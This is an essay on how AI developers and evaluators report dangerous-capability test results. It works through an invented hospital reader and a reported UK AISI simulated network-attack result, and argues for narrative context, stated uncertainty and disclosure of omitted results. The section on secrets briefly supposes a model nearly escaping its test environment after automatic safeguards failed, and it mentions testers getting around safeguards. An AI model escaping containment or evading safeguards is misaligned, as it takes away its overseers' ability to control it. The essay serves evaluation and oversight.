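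Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new indicators and made several existing ones stricter. It also scored 13 companies, four of them for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. The drop of about a third in the average score therefore doesn't measure how much less companies now disclose. Suppose the four newcomers averaged 25 points. The other nine companies would then have averaged about 47, and the newcomers alone would account for 7 of the 18 points by which the average fell. The stricter indicators would account for some of the rest, including part of Meta's fall. Transparency may well have declined, but finding out by how much would require scoring the same companies in both years on the indicators that stayed the same.

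### What a reader has to decide

A checklist can grow without limit, so it helps to start from a decision. Imagine that the head of security at a hospital reads that a new AI model can carry out cyberattacks, and has to decide whether to bring forward an expensive upgrade. The text beside the score should answer the questions on which that decision depends:

| Question for the reader | What the publisher should write |
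|---|---|
| What exactly is the publisher claiming? | The claim in one sentence, and what it doesn't cover |
| Does the test resemble the danger I face? | The content of the test, with an example task |
| Could an attacker get the same performance, or better? | The harness and elicitation, including tools, attempts and spending limits |
| Could the result be luck? | The number of runs and a range for the score |
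| Is the score high? | How well people with stated qualifications do |
| Does the result apply to the model on sale? | Whether the safeguards were on or off |
| Did the publisher pick a flattering result? | Tests, model versions and runs that it left out |
| How would success in the test lead to harm? | The steps from test to harm, including those nobody tested |
| Why should I believe this? | Who ran the test, who checked it and who could veto publication |
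| When should I change my mind? | Evidence that would change the conclusion |

STREAM covers most of this list but is weaker on omitted results. It requires developers to report important variations of a test or to state that they ran none. A developer could still run five different benchmarks, publish three and satisfy the standard for each of those three. METR's three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol showed that discarded runs matter just as much.

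A statement about safeguards also needs a point of comparison. *AI Risk Profiles* (Sherman and Eisenberg, 2024) proposed a standard report for people who buy AI systems. The report includes a table of nine kinds of risk, with a tick for each one the developer has taken steps to reduce. Sherman and Eisenberg point out that readers need to know what the reduced risk is being compared with. A developer that claims its filters block 90% of dangerous answers might be comparing the product with a model that has no safeguards, or with last year's product.

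Sherman and Eisenberg considered giving each risk a score instead, but decided against it because, without data on actual harm, the weights would mostly reflect the opinions of whoever chose them. The ticks, however, give a remote danger the same weight as a common one. Writing out the link from test to harm avoids both problems, though it takes a few more sentences. For the hospital, one could write that the model can move through a network once inside, that nobody tested whether it can get in, and that if it did, the harm would depend on how quickly staff noticed.

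Developers most often neglect the last item, evidence that would change the conclusion, and it takes little effort to provide. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer sends five conditions to the British and American AI institutes before testing a model. One condition is that novices do at least 30 percentage points better with the model's help, and another is that testers get past the safeguards at least 40% of the time. If three of the five hold, the model moves to a higher risk level. Reed and colleagues add that such a list doesn't have to bind the company. A developer can change its interpretation when it learns something new, but readers will be able to see the change.

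### One result written three ways

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can take over a simulated company network. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, it reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the model had done so in 6 of 10.

Somebody who wanted to publish only a number could write:

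> Simulated network attack: 30% in April, 60% in May.

A reader can correctly conclude that the model sometimes succeeds. But the hospital's head of security might also think that it has become twice as good or could break into 60% of real networks. The percentages also don't show how many attempts AISI ran.

AISI did not give these results a risk level, but a publisher that prefers labels might write:

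> Cyberattack capability: High.

A rating of High shows readers that the publisher takes the matter seriously. If the April and May versions are both rated High, the rating hides the possible improvement between them. If High starts at 50%, the model moves up a level from April to May, and the change looks more certain than it is.

The third version gives the number with a narrative:

> Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts in April (95% interval: 11% to 60%). A newer version did so in 6 of 10 in May (31% to 83%). The newer version may be better, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The model can therefore attack a small, weakly defended network once it has access.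 This test can't establish whether it could defeat a well-defended one, but a test with active defenders could.

The three versions lead to different answers:

| Question | Number alone | Label alone | Number with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the model complete the simulated attack? | Yes, sometimes | Probably | Yes, sometimes |
| Is the newer version better? | It seems twice as good | No information | Perhaps |
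| Could it take over a well-defended network? | It seems so | It seems so | Unknown |
| Which organisations should worry first? | No information | No information | Those with weak defences |

The second row includes "perhaps" because the number of attempts was small. Even if both versions had a true success rate of 45%, their results would differ by three or more successes in about 26% of such comparisons. With 100 attempts each and the same observed percentages, the intervals would be about 22% to 40% and 50% to 69%, and the improvement would be clear.

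Other conclusions don't need more attempts. Three successes are enough to show that the model can complete this attack, and an attacker can usually try again. Even if the true success rate were only 11%, the bottom of the April interval, an attacker with five independent tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time. We would also learn nothing about other networks from more attempts on this one, because both intervals describe what would happen if AISI repeated the same test.

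The hospital's head of security can act on the narrative. If nobody at the hospital watches for alarms, its network resembles the simulated one in the respect that matters most, and the upgrade is urgent. If a team monitors the network day and night, the test is a much weaker reason to spend the money now. Specialists would also want to know which tools the model had, how much computing power it was given and whether its refusals were switched off. Those details can go in a linked report, but the safeguards should be mentioned beside the score whenever the public version of the model would behave differently.

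### Length, boilerplate and selective wording

The narrative above is more than ten times as long as the bare number, and OpenAI published about forty results with Astra. Applying all 28 STREAM criteria separately to each result would take more than a thousand answers. McCaslin and colleagues reply that many criteria need only a sentence or two, that developers can state shared details once, and that their three-page template could even save time. These points address the effort of writing better than the effort of reading. To reduce the reading, a developer could reserve the full account for results that support an important claim, such as a decision to release a model, and put the rest in a table. Reuel and colleagues' two views of the same record are another practical way to do this.

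Narratives can also turn into boilerplate. If every system card contains the sentence "benchmark results may not reflect real-world performance", readers will learn to skip it. Company reports to US investors already contain many statements about AI that would fit almost any company. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions, such as how a developer created a test, with specific ones, such as whether someone independently reviewed the answer key. Editors could similarly check whether each sentence could stand unchanged beside a different score, and keep those that could not, such as "The network had no active defenders".

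A more serious objection is that prose gives a company more room to persuade. It can describe a weak result as "encouraging", or mention the one limitation that makes the model look safer. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that developers have reasons to disclose selectively. It also discusses "safetywashing", where a company publishes documents and metrics that make it look safe without making anyone safer. It proposes making the model's documentation, acceptable-use rules and licence consistent with one another, and adding outside audits.

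Checking that a company's documents agree exposes contradictions, but the company can leave the same fact out of all of them. Audits are a stronger remedy. Fixed questions also help, because a company that has to answer "Which results did you leave out?" must disclose them, openly refuse or lie. Banning the narrative would not remove the bias, because a company that publishes only numbers still chooses the benchmarks, the harness and which rivals to compare itself with, and readers would have no explanation that might reveal those choices.

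### Secrets and dangerous details

Some information should stay out of a public document. A description of how testers got around a model's safeguards could help attackers do the same, and a complete question about modifying a virus could be dangerous by itself. Developers also want to protect commercial methods and keep test questions out of training data.

McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out such details and still get credit if it gives them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, which then confirms in the system card what it has seen. The body might state, for example, that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities, without revealing the prompts. Often the developer can also black out part of the text. A reader can judge how hard a question about a virus is without knowing the virus's name, and publishing one example does little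 to contaminate a test with hundreds of questions.

The same approach can work for a whole report, with a summary for the public and a full version for regulators or auditors. The EU divides its Model Reports in roughly this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) compares the two formats for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Other developers can learn from a detailed public report how the evaluators found a weakness. But such a report takes longer to prepare and review, it may expose vulnerabilities or trade secrets, and companies may refuse to take part if they expect one to be published.

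A summary is easier to agree to but leads to disputes over what it should include. If a model nearly escapes from its test environment and an engineer happens to notice in time, the company may want to leave this out because no harm resulted, although the incident shows that the automatic safeguards failed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators state whether the omitted material matters to their conclusions. Readers can rely on the public text if the evaluators write, "We removed two passages, and neither affects our conclusion," but have to rely on the evaluators themselves if they write, "We removed the main evidence for our conclusion."

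Evaluators can write the second sentence only if the company has no veto. METR's Frontier Risk Report is a useful precedent because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to confidential information and let it publish without their approval. OpenAI had kept a right of approval over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Even the Frontier Risk Report lacks some supporting context, and METR didn't mark each place where something was missing.

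Regulators and auditors who receive the full report could also help the public by comparing it with the summary. Auditors already see the evidence behind a company's Level 3 valuations, while investors see only the notes. An auditor of an AI model could likewise state publicly whether someone who read only the summary would reach the same conclusion about the risk as someone who read the full report.
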